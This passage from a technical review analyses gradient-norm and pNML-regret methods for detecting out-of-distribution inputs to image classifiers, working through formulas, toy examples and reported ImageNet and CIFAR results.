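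The two factors of GradNorm also depend on each other. If the last layer has no bias terms, doubling the features doubles every logit. For input B, this changes the probabilities from $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ to about $(0.66, 0.24, 0.11)$, and the score almost quadruples, from 0.67 to 2.60. An OOD image that happens to produce large features therefore gets a higher score both from the features themselves and from the confidence they cause.

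Whether ID or OOD inputs have larger gradients can depend on the target, but later papers often blur the difference between the two targets. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* that gradients are generally smaller for ID data and that this observation inspired GradNorm, but they later correctly describe GradNorm's gradients as lower for OOD data. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) cites GradNorm in support of its approach, next to a finding that OOD inputs have larger gradients.

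The same confusion probably affected a published comparison. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Wang and Ji, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.107 for GradNorm with a CIFAR-10 network and SVHN as the OOD data. A value that far below 0.5 suggests that Wang and Ji treated a large gradient as evidence of novelty. Reversing the sign of the score gives an AUROC of 0.893. For a CIFAR-100 network on SVHN, reversing the sign also gives 0.893, slightly more than the 0.881 of Wang and Ji's own method.

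For vision transformers, the same paper gives GradNorm values between 0.53 and 0.73. If Wang and Ji used the same sign for these networks, OOD images had the larger gradients, and GradNorm in its original direction would have done worse than chance. That would be consistent with the large OOD features that *Mahalanobis++* describes.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a 101-layer residual network pretrained on ImageNet. For OOD inputs, they used 10,000 images each from iNaturalist, SUN and Places, all from classes that ImageNet does not contain, and 5,640 images of textures. The table gives averages over the four datasets. ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, uses a high temperature and, in its full form, slightly alters each image. Huang and colleagues left out the alteration because it did not help on ImageNet.

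| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.96% | 0.793 |
| ODIN | 72.99% | 0.826 |
| Energy | 71.03% | 0.827 |
| Mahalanobis | 81.69% | 0.620 |
| GradNorm | 54.70% | 0.863 |

GradNorm had the lowest FPR95 on every dataset except Textures, where it had 61% and the Mahalanobis score had 52%. On a second network, DenseNet-121, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 41.00%, compared with 51.29% for energy. Their AUROCs were close, at 0.881 and 0.873, so most of GradNorm's advantage on that network was at the one threshold that FPR95 uses.

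On the smaller CIFAR images, GradNorm again had the best averages. Its FPR95 was 28.39% for a CIFAR-10 network and 56.10% for a CIFAR-100 network, compared with 37.16% and 70.57% for the best competitors. But it was weaker on photographs of places, where its AUROC for the CIFAR-100 network was 0.660, compared with 0.730 for energy. None of the CIFAR tests used near-OOD images. A later section compares GradNorm with newer detectors on common benchmarks.

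### Layers, norms, temperature and model size

Huang and colleagues varied each part of the method on the ImageNet network. Their comparison of layers is the most relevant to what the gradient measures, because only the weights before the last layer can change the features.

| Weights included in the gradient | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (nearest the image) | 73.52% | 0.764 |
| Block 2 | 74.34% | 0.766 |
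| Block 3 | 71.73% | 0.781 |
| Block 4 | 65.07% | 0.851 |
| All layers | 69.35% | 0.811 |
| Last layer only | 54.70% | 0.863 |

Adding the other layers' gradients to the last layer's made detection worse, but those layers may still contain useful information. The L1 norm sums the absolute derivatives of all the weights, so a layer with millions of weights can dominate the total even when a smaller layer's gradient is more informative.

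Each factor alone was much weaker than the product. The feature factor had an average FPR95 of 71.00% and an AUROC of 0.747, and the output factor had 73.18% and 0.817. So the two factors, though related, made partly different errors on ImageNet.

The choice of norm mattered as much as the choice of layer. Replacing the L1 norm with the L2 norm, which squares the derivatives before adding them, raised FPR95 from 54.70% to 76.83%. Using the L∞ norm, which keeps only the largest derivative, raised it to 83.56%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the L1 norm works best because it treats all the derivatives equally, whereas higher-order norms emphasize the large ones.

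The formula allows a more specific explanation. For any order $q$, the norm of the last-layer gradient is $\lVert h \rVert_q \lVert p - u \rVert_q$ at $T = 1$. Suppose the network divides its probability equally among $m$ classes:

$$\lVert p - u \rVert_1 = 2\left(1 - \frac{m}{C}\right), \qquad \lVert p - u \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{C}}$$

When a prediction over 1,000 classes changes from certainty in one class to an even split among ten, the L1 output factor falls by less than 1%, from 1.998 to 1.98, while the L2 version falls by more than two thirds, from about 1 to 0.31. ImageNet contains many similar classes, including over a hundred breeds of dog, so a network may well split its prediction among several classes on an ordinary image. Such a split barely lowers the L1 factor, which is low only when the prediction is spread over hundreds of classes.

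The best order still depends on the OOD data. An order of 0.8 lowered FPR95 on Textures from 61% to 33% but raised it on iNaturalist from 50% to 66%.

Changing the temperature gives a further check on the formula. As $T$ falls towards zero, every prediction becomes nearly certain, the output factor approaches its maximum for all inputs, and only the feature factor can still separate them. At $T = 1/16$ the average FPR95 was 70.95%, almost the same as for the feature factor alone. At $T = 1024$ it was 70.87%. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline at high temperatures to the output factor shrinking towards zero, but shrinking all scores in the same proportion would leave their order unchanged. The information in the factor must have changed. For large $T$,

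$$p_k - \frac{1}{C} \approx \frac{f_k - \bar f}{CT}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average logit. The output factor then ranks inputs by how widely their logits spread around the average, and no longer by the probabilities of the ordinary softmax.

GradNorm also did worse on wider networks. Tripling the width of a 50-layer network raised FPR95 from 56.91% to 61.74%. For a 101-layer network, it raised FPR95 from 55.84% to 66.20% and lowered AUROC from 0.846 to 0.789. Doubling the depth at the standard width lowered FPR95 by only about one point. The 55.84% is slightly higher than the 54.70% in the main results for what appears to be the same network. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is small compared with the effect of width.

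The GradNorm paper concludes that having too many parameters can make the gradients of ID and OOD data harder to distinguish. It does not report how the other detectors perform on the wider networks, so GradNorm may not be the only one affected. The paper also compares layers, norms and temperatures on the same four OOD datasets used for its main results. Some of GradNorm's lead may therefore come from choosing settings that suited those datasets.

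### Scores that need no gradient

If GradNorm is a product of two quantities from the forward pass, other such products might work just as well. Igoe and colleagues tested this in 2022 by replacing the output factor with either the maximum softmax probability or the negative energy. For both, a high value indicates a familiar input. They used each output score alone and multiplied by $\lVert h \rVert_1$. The table gives average AUROC for the small datasets, which are the six combinations of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 described in the previous section, and for the ImageNet test, which repeats the one by Huang and colleagues.

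| Output score | Small datasets, alone | Small datasets, times $\lVert h \rVert_1$ | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, times $\lVert h \rVert_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.932 | 0.913 | 0.792 | 0.821 |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.896 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| Distance from uniform | 0.935 | 0.906 (GradNorm) | 0.816 | 0.864 (GradNorm) |

In five of the six combinations of small datasets, the distance of the prediction from uniform did better by itself than as part of GradNorm. The exception was the CIFAR-10 network tested on SVHN, where the feature factor raised AUROC from 0.948 to 0.995. For the SVHN network tested on MNIST, the same factor lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.735. Igoe and colleagues used only one trained network per dataset, so gaps of two or three points could change with other networks. But their argument holds even if the output score only matches GradNorm, because a match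 without gradients would still show that the gradient was unnecessary.

On ImageNet, the feature factor improved all three output scores, and $\lVert h \rVert_1$ times energy beat GradNorm on all four OOD datasets. Unlike the last-layer gradient, the energy depends on the overall level of the logits. Replacing $\lVert h \rVert_1$ with a norm of order 0.3 raised the average AUROC to 0.917. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not quite fair, because they chose the order using the test data.

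They suggest that confidence alone worked on the small datasets because small networks are less overconfident on OOD inputs. This may also help explain why GradNorm did worse on wider networks, since its output factor relies on confidence.

ExGrad is the name that Igoe and colleagues gave to their own gradient score, which draws labels from the network's prediction. For a label $c$ and the last layer, the error is $1 - p_c$ on the labeled class, and the errors on the other classes also add up to $1 - p_c$. At $T = 1$ the score is therefore

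$$S_{\text{EG}}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \lVert \nabla_W \log p_c \rVert_1 = 2 \lVert h \rVert_1 \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c (1 - p_c)$$

Here a high score means that an input is novel. In the three-class example, A scores 1.30 and B scores 2.48, as expected. But the two factors work against each other, as they do in the trace of the Fisher information. If A's features had a total size of 7 instead of 3.5, its score of 2.59 would make it appear more novel than B, even though its features would be larger and its prediction just as confident.

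In the same experiments, Igoe and colleagues reversed ExGrad's output factor, using $1 - \sum_c p_c(1-p_c)$ so that it would be high for familiar inputs, and multiplied it by $\lVert h \rVert_1$. Average AUROC on ImageNet fell from 0.799 for the output factor alone to 0.748 for the product. A conflict between the factors can't explain this drop, because both were now higher for familiar inputs.

On iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, the product had AUROCs of 0.748, 0.787, 0.729 and 0.729. Huang and colleagues had found almost the same values, 0.743, 0.787, 0.728 and 0.728, for the feature factor alone on the same type of network. The output factor therefore seems to have been almost constant. That would happen if the code averaged the terms $p_c(1-p_c)$ over the 1,000 classes instead of adding them, because the average is always below 0.001. If so, this result doesn't show whether the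 two factors work well together.

### Replies in defense of gradients

Wang and Ji give the most direct defense of gradient scores. They aim to use a single trained network to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more training data could reduce. They argue on theoretical grounds that the ExGrad score, multiplied by the average size of a small random change to the weights, is an upper limit on how much that change would alter the network's prediction. If so, such changes can't alter the prediction much when the ExGrad score is low.

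The limit is correct but loose. The proof bounds the part of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that is proportional to the weight change $\Delta\theta$, and that part is exactly zero, because the gradients of the log-probabilities cancel when weighted by the probabilities. What remains depends on the square of the change. For independent random changes with variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta + \Delta\theta}\right)\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \operatorname{tr} F(x)$$

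so the trace of the Fisher information from the previous section, not ExGrad, approximates the average change. An upper limit also does not guarantee that inputs with high ExGrad scores have unstable predictions.

Wang and Ji's experiments are a stronger argument. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks, ExGrad did about as well as the distance from uniform or slightly worse, which agrees with Igoe and colleagues. But on the CIFAR-100 network, ExGrad did much better. With SVHN as the OOD data, it had an AUROC of 0.800, while the distance from uniform had 0.504, no better than chance. With LSUN, the values were 0.769 and 0.417. For this network, the gradient contained information that the output probabilities lacked.

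That information could still have come from the features. Wang and Ji's score, REGrad, weights the squared gradient length for each class by the square root of that class's probability. When they used only the last layer, the score was again a function of $h$ and $p$. Its AUROC for the CIFAR-100 network on SVHN was 0.867, compared with 0.814 when all layers were weighted equally. So the improvement over the output probabilities did not require gradients from earlier layers. Wang and Ji did not test the size of the features by itself, so their results don't show how much of the improvement it accounted for.

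Their complete method gives later layers more weight and averages the gradients of an image with those of slightly noisy copies. It had the highest AUROC in seven of eight combinations of training and OOD data. It took 76 seconds to process 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the output score took 2.5 seconds. However, the output score could process 32 images at a time and the gradient method only one.

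Another reply is that features and gradients are not really alternatives. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) writes several OOD scores, including some that do not explicitly use gradients, as projections of parameter gradients. It notes that, by the chain rule, high activations correspond to high parameter gradients. GradNorm's formula is a simple case, since the score can be described in terms of either features or gradients. But this correspondence does not make the gradient a better explanation, because if $h$ and $p$ already determine a score, describing it as a gradient adds no information about the input.

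Wu and colleagues argue that the problem is reducing a gradient to its length, which discards its direction. They project each gradient onto a small number of directions typical of the training data and give the result to six existing detectors in place of the usual features or outputs. On ImageNet, this raised the AUROC of five detectors and lowered that of the sixth, the Mahalanobis score. GradNorm's formula and the experiments by Igoe and colleagues both concern lengths, so they do not rule out useful information in a gradient's direction.

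### Testing the feature-extraction hypothesis

In the 2022 paper, Igoe and colleagues also challenge the hypothesis behind many gradient scores, that a large gradient reveals missing features. They observe that GradNorm's gradient is the first step towards fitting a dataset that contains one image with random labels. A network can fit this dataset just by producing a uniform prediction for that image, without learning any general relationship between images and classes, so it may not need new features.

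The last layer's gradient treats the features as fixed, so a score based only on that gradient can't measure how much the features would have to change. When GradNorm separates ID from OOD images, it uses the size of the existing features and the shape of the prediction, so the feature-extraction hypothesis can't explain its success.

Gradients of the whole network could in principle reflect missing features, but experiments show no clear benefit from using them. Across the small datasets, extending GradNorm from the last layer to all layers lowered its average AUROC from 0.906 to 0.892. For ExGrad, the two versions scored almost the same, 0.925 and 0.926. If gradients worked by revealing inadequate features, including the layers that produce those features should have improved detection.

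Wang and Ji varied how much each layer counted, and so got a more favorable estimate of what earlier layers contribute. Across seven combinations of datasets, weighting all layers equally beat using the last layer alone in four and did worse in three. An intermediate weighting beat both in all seven, improving AUROC by 0.1 to 2.5 points over the last layer alone. They chose this weighting for its overall performance on their tasks, which may have inflated the smaller gains. Earlier layers may contribute something, but most of the signal is available without them.

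Igoe and colleagues wanted a score that would depend on learning a real relationship between images and classes. Their answer was BatchGrad, which adds one training image $x_i$ from each class $i$ to the new image before calculating the gradient:

$$S_{\text{BG}}(x) = \sum_{y=1}^{C} p_y(x) \left\lVert \nabla_\theta \left( \log p_y(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{C} \log p_i(x_i) \right) \right\rVert_1$$

They reasoned that if gradients detect missing features, BatchGrad should work better with all layers than with the last one. But its average AUROC was 0.787 with all layers and 0.925 with the last layer.

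The large gap comes from the CIFAR-10 network alone, where the version with all layers had AUROCs of 0.505 and 0.502, no better than chance. For the other four combinations, the average AUROC was 0.929 with all layers and 0.928 with the last layer. On the same CIFAR-10 network, ExGrad with all layers had AUROCs of 0.921 and 0.918, so the gradient of the new image did contain a usable signal, and adding the training images removed it.

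One possible reason lies in the formula. Write $a_y$ for the gradient of $\log p_y(x)$ on the new image and $b$ for the combined gradient of the training images. Suppose that for every weight $i$ the training images have the larger derivative, so $|b_i| > |a_{y,i}|$ for every label. Then each absolute value in the norm is $|b_i| + \operatorname{sign}(b_i)\, a_{y,i}$, and averaging over the labels gives

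$$S_{\text{BG}}(x) = \lVert b \rVert_1 + \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(b_i) \sum_{y=1}^{C} p_y\, a_{y,i} = \lVert b \rVert_1$$

The last sum is zero because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero when weighted by the network's predicted probabilities. In that case the score depends only on the training images. Checking whether this happened in the CIFAR-10 network would require inspecting its gradients, but a score can evidently perform no better than chance for reasons unrelated to the quality of the features.

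BatchGrad also does not quite do what Igoe and colleagues wanted, because it does not make the network keep its correct answers on the training images while it learns the new one. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so adding training images to the loss just adds a vector to the first step. Only further training, or information about the curvature of the loss, would show whether learning the new image conflicts with keeping those answers.

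The 0.787 is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. The failure of all-layer gradients to improve on the last layer is better evidence, and together with the algebra it makes missing features an unlikely explanation for why the gradient norms that Igoe and colleagues tested work. None of this applies to methods that refit the network, because two inputs with identical gradient norms can behave very differently after refitting.

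Suppose a classifier has two classes, two features and no bias terms. The training data contain 1,000 examples with features $(1, 0)$, half from class A and half from class B. No training example has the second feature, whose weights have stayed at zero. The classifier receives one input with features $(1, 0)$ and another with features $(0, 1)$. It gives each class a probability of 50% for both inputs, and $\lVert h \rVert_1$ is 1 for both. GradNorm, ExGrad and every other score that uses only the size of the features and the prediction are therefore the same for both inputs.

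If the classifier is refitted with the familiar input labeled A, the probability of A rises only to 501/1001, or about 50.05%, because a thousand other examples constrain it. If it is refitted with the novel input labeled A, the probability can approach 100% because no other examples constrain it. The same is true of label B. The probabilities that the two refitted classifiers give to their own labels therefore add up to about 1.001 for the familiar input and almost 2 for the novel input.

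## Refitting a classifier with the new point under every possible label

The sum in the two-feature example, of the probability each refitted classifier gives to the label it was refitted with, is the basis of predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML). Yaniv Fogel and Meir Feder proposed pNML in 2018 for making predictions, and later papers also used it to detect OOD inputs.

### The procedure and its regret

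For a test input $x$ and a classifier with $C$ classes, pNML works as follows:

1. Add $x$ to the training data with the first label.
2. Refit the classifier to the enlarged dataset.
3. Record $\hat p_1$, the probability that the refitted classifier gives to the first label on $x$.
4. Go back to the original training data and repeat the process for every other label, which gives $\hat p_2, \dots, \hat p_C$.
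5. Add up the recorded probabilities and take the logarithm of the sum.

$$K(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \hat p_c, \qquad q(c) = \frac{\hat p_c}{K(x)}, \qquad \Gamma(x) = \log K(x)$$

Here $q$ is the pNML prediction and $\Gamma$ is the regret, which serves as the OOD score. Suppose the cat-and-dog network gives "cat" a probability of 99% for both a picture of a pizza and a picture of an ordinary cat. For the pizza, refitting with the label "cat" raises this to 99.5%, and refitting with the label "dog" gives "dog" 90%. These probabilities sum to 1.895, so the regret is 0.64 and the pNML prediction is almost evenly split between the two labels. For the cat, refitting with each label might give "cat" 99% and "dog" 3%, which sum to 1.02, so the regret is only 0.02.

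Regret is measured against an imaginary competitor, often called a genie, that knows the true label of the test input. The genie must use the same type of model and fit the test input together with all the training data, so it assigns the true label $y$ probability $\hat p_y$. The log-loss of a learner that predicts $q$ without knowing the label exceeds the genie's by $\log \hat p_y - \log q(y)$, and this difference is the regret. Likelihood regret makes a similar comparison for generative models.

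With the pNML prediction, this gap is $\log K$ whichever label is true. Any other prediction gives at least one label a lower probability, so its gap would be larger if that label were true. Therefore $\log K$ is the smallest gap a learner can guarantee. The original network does not guarantee this gap. If the true label of the pizza were "dog", the network's gap would be $\log(0.90/0.01) = 4.5$, compared with 0.64 for pNML.

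### Hard to fit and easy to fit

A high regret means that the model can easily fit several different labels. A large gradient does not imply a high regret. An ordinary cat image labeled "dog" produces a large gradient, but the other cat images in the training data keep the probability of "dog" low even after refitting, so the regret is low.

The regret also differs from the distance the weights move. In the two-feature example, refitting with the familiar input labeled A changes the difference between its two logits by only 0.002. With the novel input, the difference can grow without limit. The weights move much farther for the novel input even though its label is easier to fit. A large move can mean either that the label was hard to fit or that no training data constrained the weights in that direction.

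The regret is useless if the model is too flexible. *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (Zhou and Levine, 2020), which uses an older name for pNML, gives an example with logistic regression on two-dimensional data. The method predicted roughly equal probabilities over most of the space away from the training points, including places where the model should extrapolate. A large neural network is far more flexible, and if it could fit every label for every input, $K$ would equal $C$ for familiar and novel inputs alike.

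Practical versions therefore limit the refitting by updating only some layers, taking only a few steps or penalizing weights that move too far. The score then reflects effort again, because a label contributes to the sum only if the network can learn it within these limits. The regret also depends on how strict the limits are.

### Fine-tuning the network for each label

Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019), in *Deep pNML*, applied the procedure to an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They added each test image to the training set with each of the ten labels in turn, and each time trained for another 10 epochs, or passes through the data. They updated only the last block of layers and the final classification layer (37,504 weights). One prediction therefore took 100 epochs of training.

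pNML had almost the same accuracy as the original network, about 92%, but reduced the average log-loss from 0.194 to 0.167. The standard deviation of the loss fell from 0.822 to 0.314, so pNML made fewer very confident mistakes. With the base-10 logarithms used here, the regret for ten classes is at most 1. Subtracting the genie's average loss of 0.027 from pNML's gives an average regret of 0.14, or a typical sum of about 1.4, so the network evidently could not fit every label within 10 epochs.

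Bibas and colleagues used 100 images of house numbers from SVHN and 100 images of random noise as OOD inputs. They used a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the ID and OOD scores were. For SVHN, the divergence was 2.95 for the regret and 0.70 for a score based on the ratio of the two largest probabilities. For noise, it was 3.58 for the regret and 0.79 for the maximum softmax probability. These differences are encouraging, but the samples are small, both OOD sets are very different from CIFAR-10, and the divergence does not measure how many OOD images a detector would miss.

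The regret also depends on how the network was trained. In another experiment, replacing some CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones raised the average regret on ordinary test images from 0.49 to 0.81 when each label had a 20% chance of being random, and to about 0.9 with more noise. A high regret can therefore come from the network rather than the input. Even with correct labels, the average of 0.49 was far above the 0.14 in the first experiment, which used a different network, a lower learning rate for fine-tuning and regularization during training. A threshold chosen for one network and fine-tuning procedure may not suit another.

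Adversarial images can be hard to fit even when their regret is not very high. Under the strongest attack, the original network's accuracy was 26%. Even after fine-tuning with the correct label, the network classified only 53% of the images correctly. Their average regret was only 0.33, compared with 0.15 for unaltered images. If a network can't easily learn the correct label, that label adds little to the sum. The divergence between the regrets of altered and unaltered images was 0.67, much lower than for SVHN or noise.

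The choice of which layers to update also affects the predictions. Updating the last two parts of the network lowered the log-loss from 0.203 to 0.173, while updating all layers raised it to 0.244. The increase is what one would expect if updating every layer let the network fit too many wrong labels.

### One step per label

Fogel, Shapira and Feder (2020), in *Efficient Data-Dependent Learnability*, replaced fine-tuning with a single step for each label. They compared an ordinary gradient step with one based on influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how a fitted model changes when a training point is added or removed. As before, let $g_c = \nabla_\theta \log p_c(x)$. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the average training loss. Adding $x$ with label $c$ and a small weight $\varepsilon$ changes the network's weights to approximately

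$$\theta_c = \theta + \varepsilon H^{-1} g_c$$

The inverse Hessian makes the step short in directions where the training loss rises steeply and long where it is nearly flat. To first order, the probability of the label becomes

$$\hat p_c \approx p_c \exp\left(\varepsilon\, g_c^\top H^{-1} g_c\right)$$

Summing over the labels and keeping only the first-order term gives a simple relation to the Fisher information:

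$$\Gamma(x) \approx \varepsilon \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c\, g_c^\top H^{-1} g_c = \varepsilon \operatorname{tr}\left(H^{-1} F(x)\right)$$

For an ordinary gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, the same calculation gives $\eta \operatorname{tr} F(x)$. The trace of the Fisher information is therefore a rough version of the regret. It leaves out the Hessian, which measures how much each parameter change raises the training loss.

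In the two-feature example, each of the 1,000 training examples has a weight of 1/1000 in the average loss. With $\varepsilon = 1/1000$, the formula gives a sum of 1.001 for the familiar input, the same as exact refitting. For the novel input, the Hessian has no inverse because the training loss is flat in the relevant direction. Adding a small constant such as 0.0001 to the diagonal makes it invertible, but the formula then gives each label a "probability" of about 74, because a single step based on local slopes can't account for probabilities leveling off at 1.

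Fogel and colleagues encountered both problems. They added 0.0001 to the diagonal and set $\varepsilon$ to half the largest value that kept the estimated probabilities at or below 1. As a result, $\varepsilon$ no longer represented the weight of one training example.

They tested the two kinds of step on the last layer of a network trained on MNIST digits, using 1,000 digits as ID inputs and 1,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as OOD inputs. The table shows the average sum $K$, with standard deviations in parentheses.

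| Step | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 1.012 (0.120) | 1.354 (0.502) |
| Influence function | 1.042 (0.080) | 1.518 (0.308) |

The gap between the averages is about 0.9 pooled standard deviations for the gradient step, 2.1 for the influence function, and 1.6 for the original network's maximum softmax probability. By this crude measure, refitting with an ordinary gradient step was less informative than confidence alone, and accounting for the curvature of the training loss made it more informative. But digits and clothing are easy to tell apart, and the results do not include AUROC or FPR95.

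The influence function requires computing the Hessian and its inverse only once, after training. Each test input then needs one gradient and one product with the inverse Hessian per class. This is practical for the last layer of a small network, but a full Hessian for millions of weights would be too large to store.

### Replacing the training data with a penalty

Zhou and Levine kept the repeated refitting but removed the training data from it. After training, they approximate the plausible values of the weights with a Gaussian distribution $Q(\theta)$, centered on or near the trained weights. For each possible label of a test input, they then find

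$$\theta_c = \arg\max_\theta \left[ \log p_\theta(c \mid x) + \log Q(\theta) \right]$$

The first term favors weights that fit the label. The second penalizes changes to the weights, most strongly in directions that the training data constrain. In tests, five or ten gradient steps per label were usually enough. The amount of computation grows with the number of classes but no longer with the size of the training set.

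Zhou and Levine measured the time per input on a single graphics processor:

| Network | Ordinary prediction | Gaussian penalty | Refitting on the training data, per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | 0.0001 s | 0.08 s | 13.83 s |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 0.0013 s | 0.37 s | 102.0 s |
| WideResNet on CIFAR-10 | 0.004 s | 1.1 s | 359.1 s |

Using the Gaussian penalty is hundreds of times faster than even one epoch of refitting, but still hundreds of times slower than an ordinary prediction. For smooth, convex losses and large training sets, the paper proves that replacing the full training data with a local approximation causes only a small error. The proof does not cover deep networks, because their losses are not convex.

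The experiments tested whether the predicted probabilities matched the actual accuracy, a property called calibration. On strongly rotated digits and heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the new predictions were better calibrated than those of the original network or of Bayesian methods that used the same Gaussian. On ordinary digits, their confidence was lower than their accuracy. Good calibration helps users decide how far to trust a prediction, but the paper does not report how well the regret separates ID from OOD inputs.

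Comparing the sums suggests that the Gaussian penalty might make detection worse. $K$ was higher with the penalty than with refitting on the real training data for almost all ordinary MNIST digits and most rotated ones, but the increase was smaller for rotated digits. This would narrow the gap in $K$ between the two groups, which a detector relies on.

During fine-tuning on the real data, the probability of the proposed label sometimes rose and fell instead of increasing steadily. Recording its highest value in the last epoch, rather than its final value, produced more cautious predictions. For one type of Gaussian, Zhou and Levine also had to choose the strength of the penalty, and they made it as weak as they could without noticeably harming performance on validation data.

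### A closed form for the last layer

Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021) avoid refitting in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They treat the penultimate features $h$ as fixed and derive a formula for the effect of adding one point to the last layer's training data. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the training images' penultimate features. The derivation has three steps.

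First, they treat the last layer as a least-squares regression that predicts logits from features. If we add a point with features $h$ and give class $c$ a target logit of $z$, the logit of that class on the new point changes from $f_c$ to $f_c + a(z - f_c)$, where

$$a = \frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad s = h^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} h$$

The number $a$, written as $x^\top g$ in the paper, is the fraction of the distance to the target that the refitted model covers. When $a = 0$, the training data prevent any change, and when $a = 1$, the model reaches the target. If part of $h$ lies outside the space spanned by the training features, $a$ is exactly 1.

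Second, they set the target logit for class $c$ to $\log S$, where $S = \sum_j e^{f_j}$ is the softmax denominator before refitting. This logit would give class $c$ a probability of 1 if the denominator stayed the same. Since $p_c = e^{f_c}/S$, the distance to the target is $\log S - f_c = -\log p_c$.

Third, they convert the new logit into a probability. Its exponential is $e^{f_c - a \log p_c} = S p_c^{1-a}$, while the exponentials of the other logits still add up to $S(1-p_c)$. Therefore

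$$\hat p_c = \frac{p_c^{1-a}}{p_c^{1-a} + 1 - p_c} = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_c^{a}(1-p_c)}$$

and the regret is

$$\Gamma = \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_c^{a}(1-p_c)}$$

This formula only approximates refitting a real classifier. The derivation uses least-squares regression on logits, while most classifiers minimize log-loss. It also changes only the logit of the proposed label and sets its target using the old softmax denominator. A model that reaches the target therefore gives the label a probability of $1/(2-p_c)$, which is only about 50% for a label whose probability started near zero.

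In the two-feature example, $a$ is about 0.001 for the familiar input and 1 for the novel one. The formula gives sums of 1.0003 and 1.33, while exact refitting gives 1.001 and almost 2. The formula ranks the two inputs correctly but underestimates how freely the classifier can fit the novel one.

The formula takes much less computation than any form of refitting. It requires one pass through the training data to compute $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$. After that, each test input needs only an ordinary prediction and a small matrix calculation.

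### Leverage and the Mahalanobis distance

To see what $a$ measures, let $u_m$ be the eigenvectors of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ and $\lambda_m$ its eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a direction in feature space, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the squared training features along that direction. In these terms,

$$s = \sum_m \frac{(u_m^\top h)^2}{\lambda_m}$$

An input has a small $s$ if its features lie along directions that the training data cover well. A feature component of a given size adds much more to $s$ in a direction where the training features were nearly always close to zero. If 1,000 training examples have features $(1,0)$ and ten have $(0,1)$, a new input with features $(1,0)$ has $a = 0.001$, while one with $(0,1)$ has $a = 0.09$.

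In regression, the leverage of a data point measures how strongly its own label affects the model's prediction for it. Once the new point is part of the dataset, its leverage is

$$h^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi + hh^\top)^{-1} h = \frac{s}{1+s} = a$$

so $a$ is exactly the new point's leverage. Fogel and colleagues found the same quantity in linear regression, where their approximation to pNML makes the predicted distribution wider as $h^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}h$ increases.

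With $N$ training images, $s$ is $1/N$ times a squared Mahalanobis distance, measured from the origin and scaled by the overall spread of the features. The class-based Mahalanobis distance instead uses the nearest class mean and the spread within each class. An input that falls between two classes, but in a direction that both classes cover well, can therefore have a low $a$ and a high class-based Mahalanobis distance.

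Leverage is usually small in a large dataset. If the training features span the whole space, their average leverage is the number of features divided by $N$, or about 0.01 for 512 features and 50,000 images. For small $a$, the regret is approximately

$$\Gamma \approx a \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c (1-p_c) \log \frac{1}{p_c}$$

This is again the product of a feature factor and an output factor. Unlike the factors in the trace of the Fisher information, both should be higher for novel inputs, because the feature factor is larger in directions the training data covers poorly and the output factor is larger when the prediction is uncertain.

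The length of the feature vector also affects the regret, because $s$ grows with the square of that length. Bibas and colleagues found that OOD images had shorter feature vectors than ID images, which would lower the regret of the OOD images and make them harder to detect. They therefore scaled all feature vectors to a length of 1 before computing $a$. However, this scaling discards the length, which GradNorm uses as a signal.

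### Confident predictions

The table shows the regret for three predictions over three classes.

| Prediction | $a = 0.1$ | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 0.9$ | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005) | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

When $a$ is small, the confident prediction has almost no regret. At $a = 0.9$ its regret is close to that of the other two, and at $a = 1$ its regret is the highest of the three.

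Bibas and colleagues write in the 2021 paper that if the model gives one label a probability of 1, the regret is zero wherever the test input lies. This is true for any fixed $a$ below 1, because $\hat p_c$ tends to zero as $p_c$ does. At $a = 1$, however, each term in the sum is $1/(2-p_c)$. (The printed term is $1/(2-p_c^2)$, but substituting $a = 1$ into the paper's formula does not produce the square.) As one probability approaches 1 and the others approach 0, the sum approaches $1 + (C-1)/2$. For three classes this is 2, so the regret is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The limiting regret therefore depends on whether the prediction becomes certain before or after $a$ reaches 1.

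The regret also falls slowly when $a$ is close to 1. At $a = 0.9$, an unlikely label contributes roughly $p_c^{0.1}$, which is below 0.01 only if the label's original probability is below $10^{-20}$.

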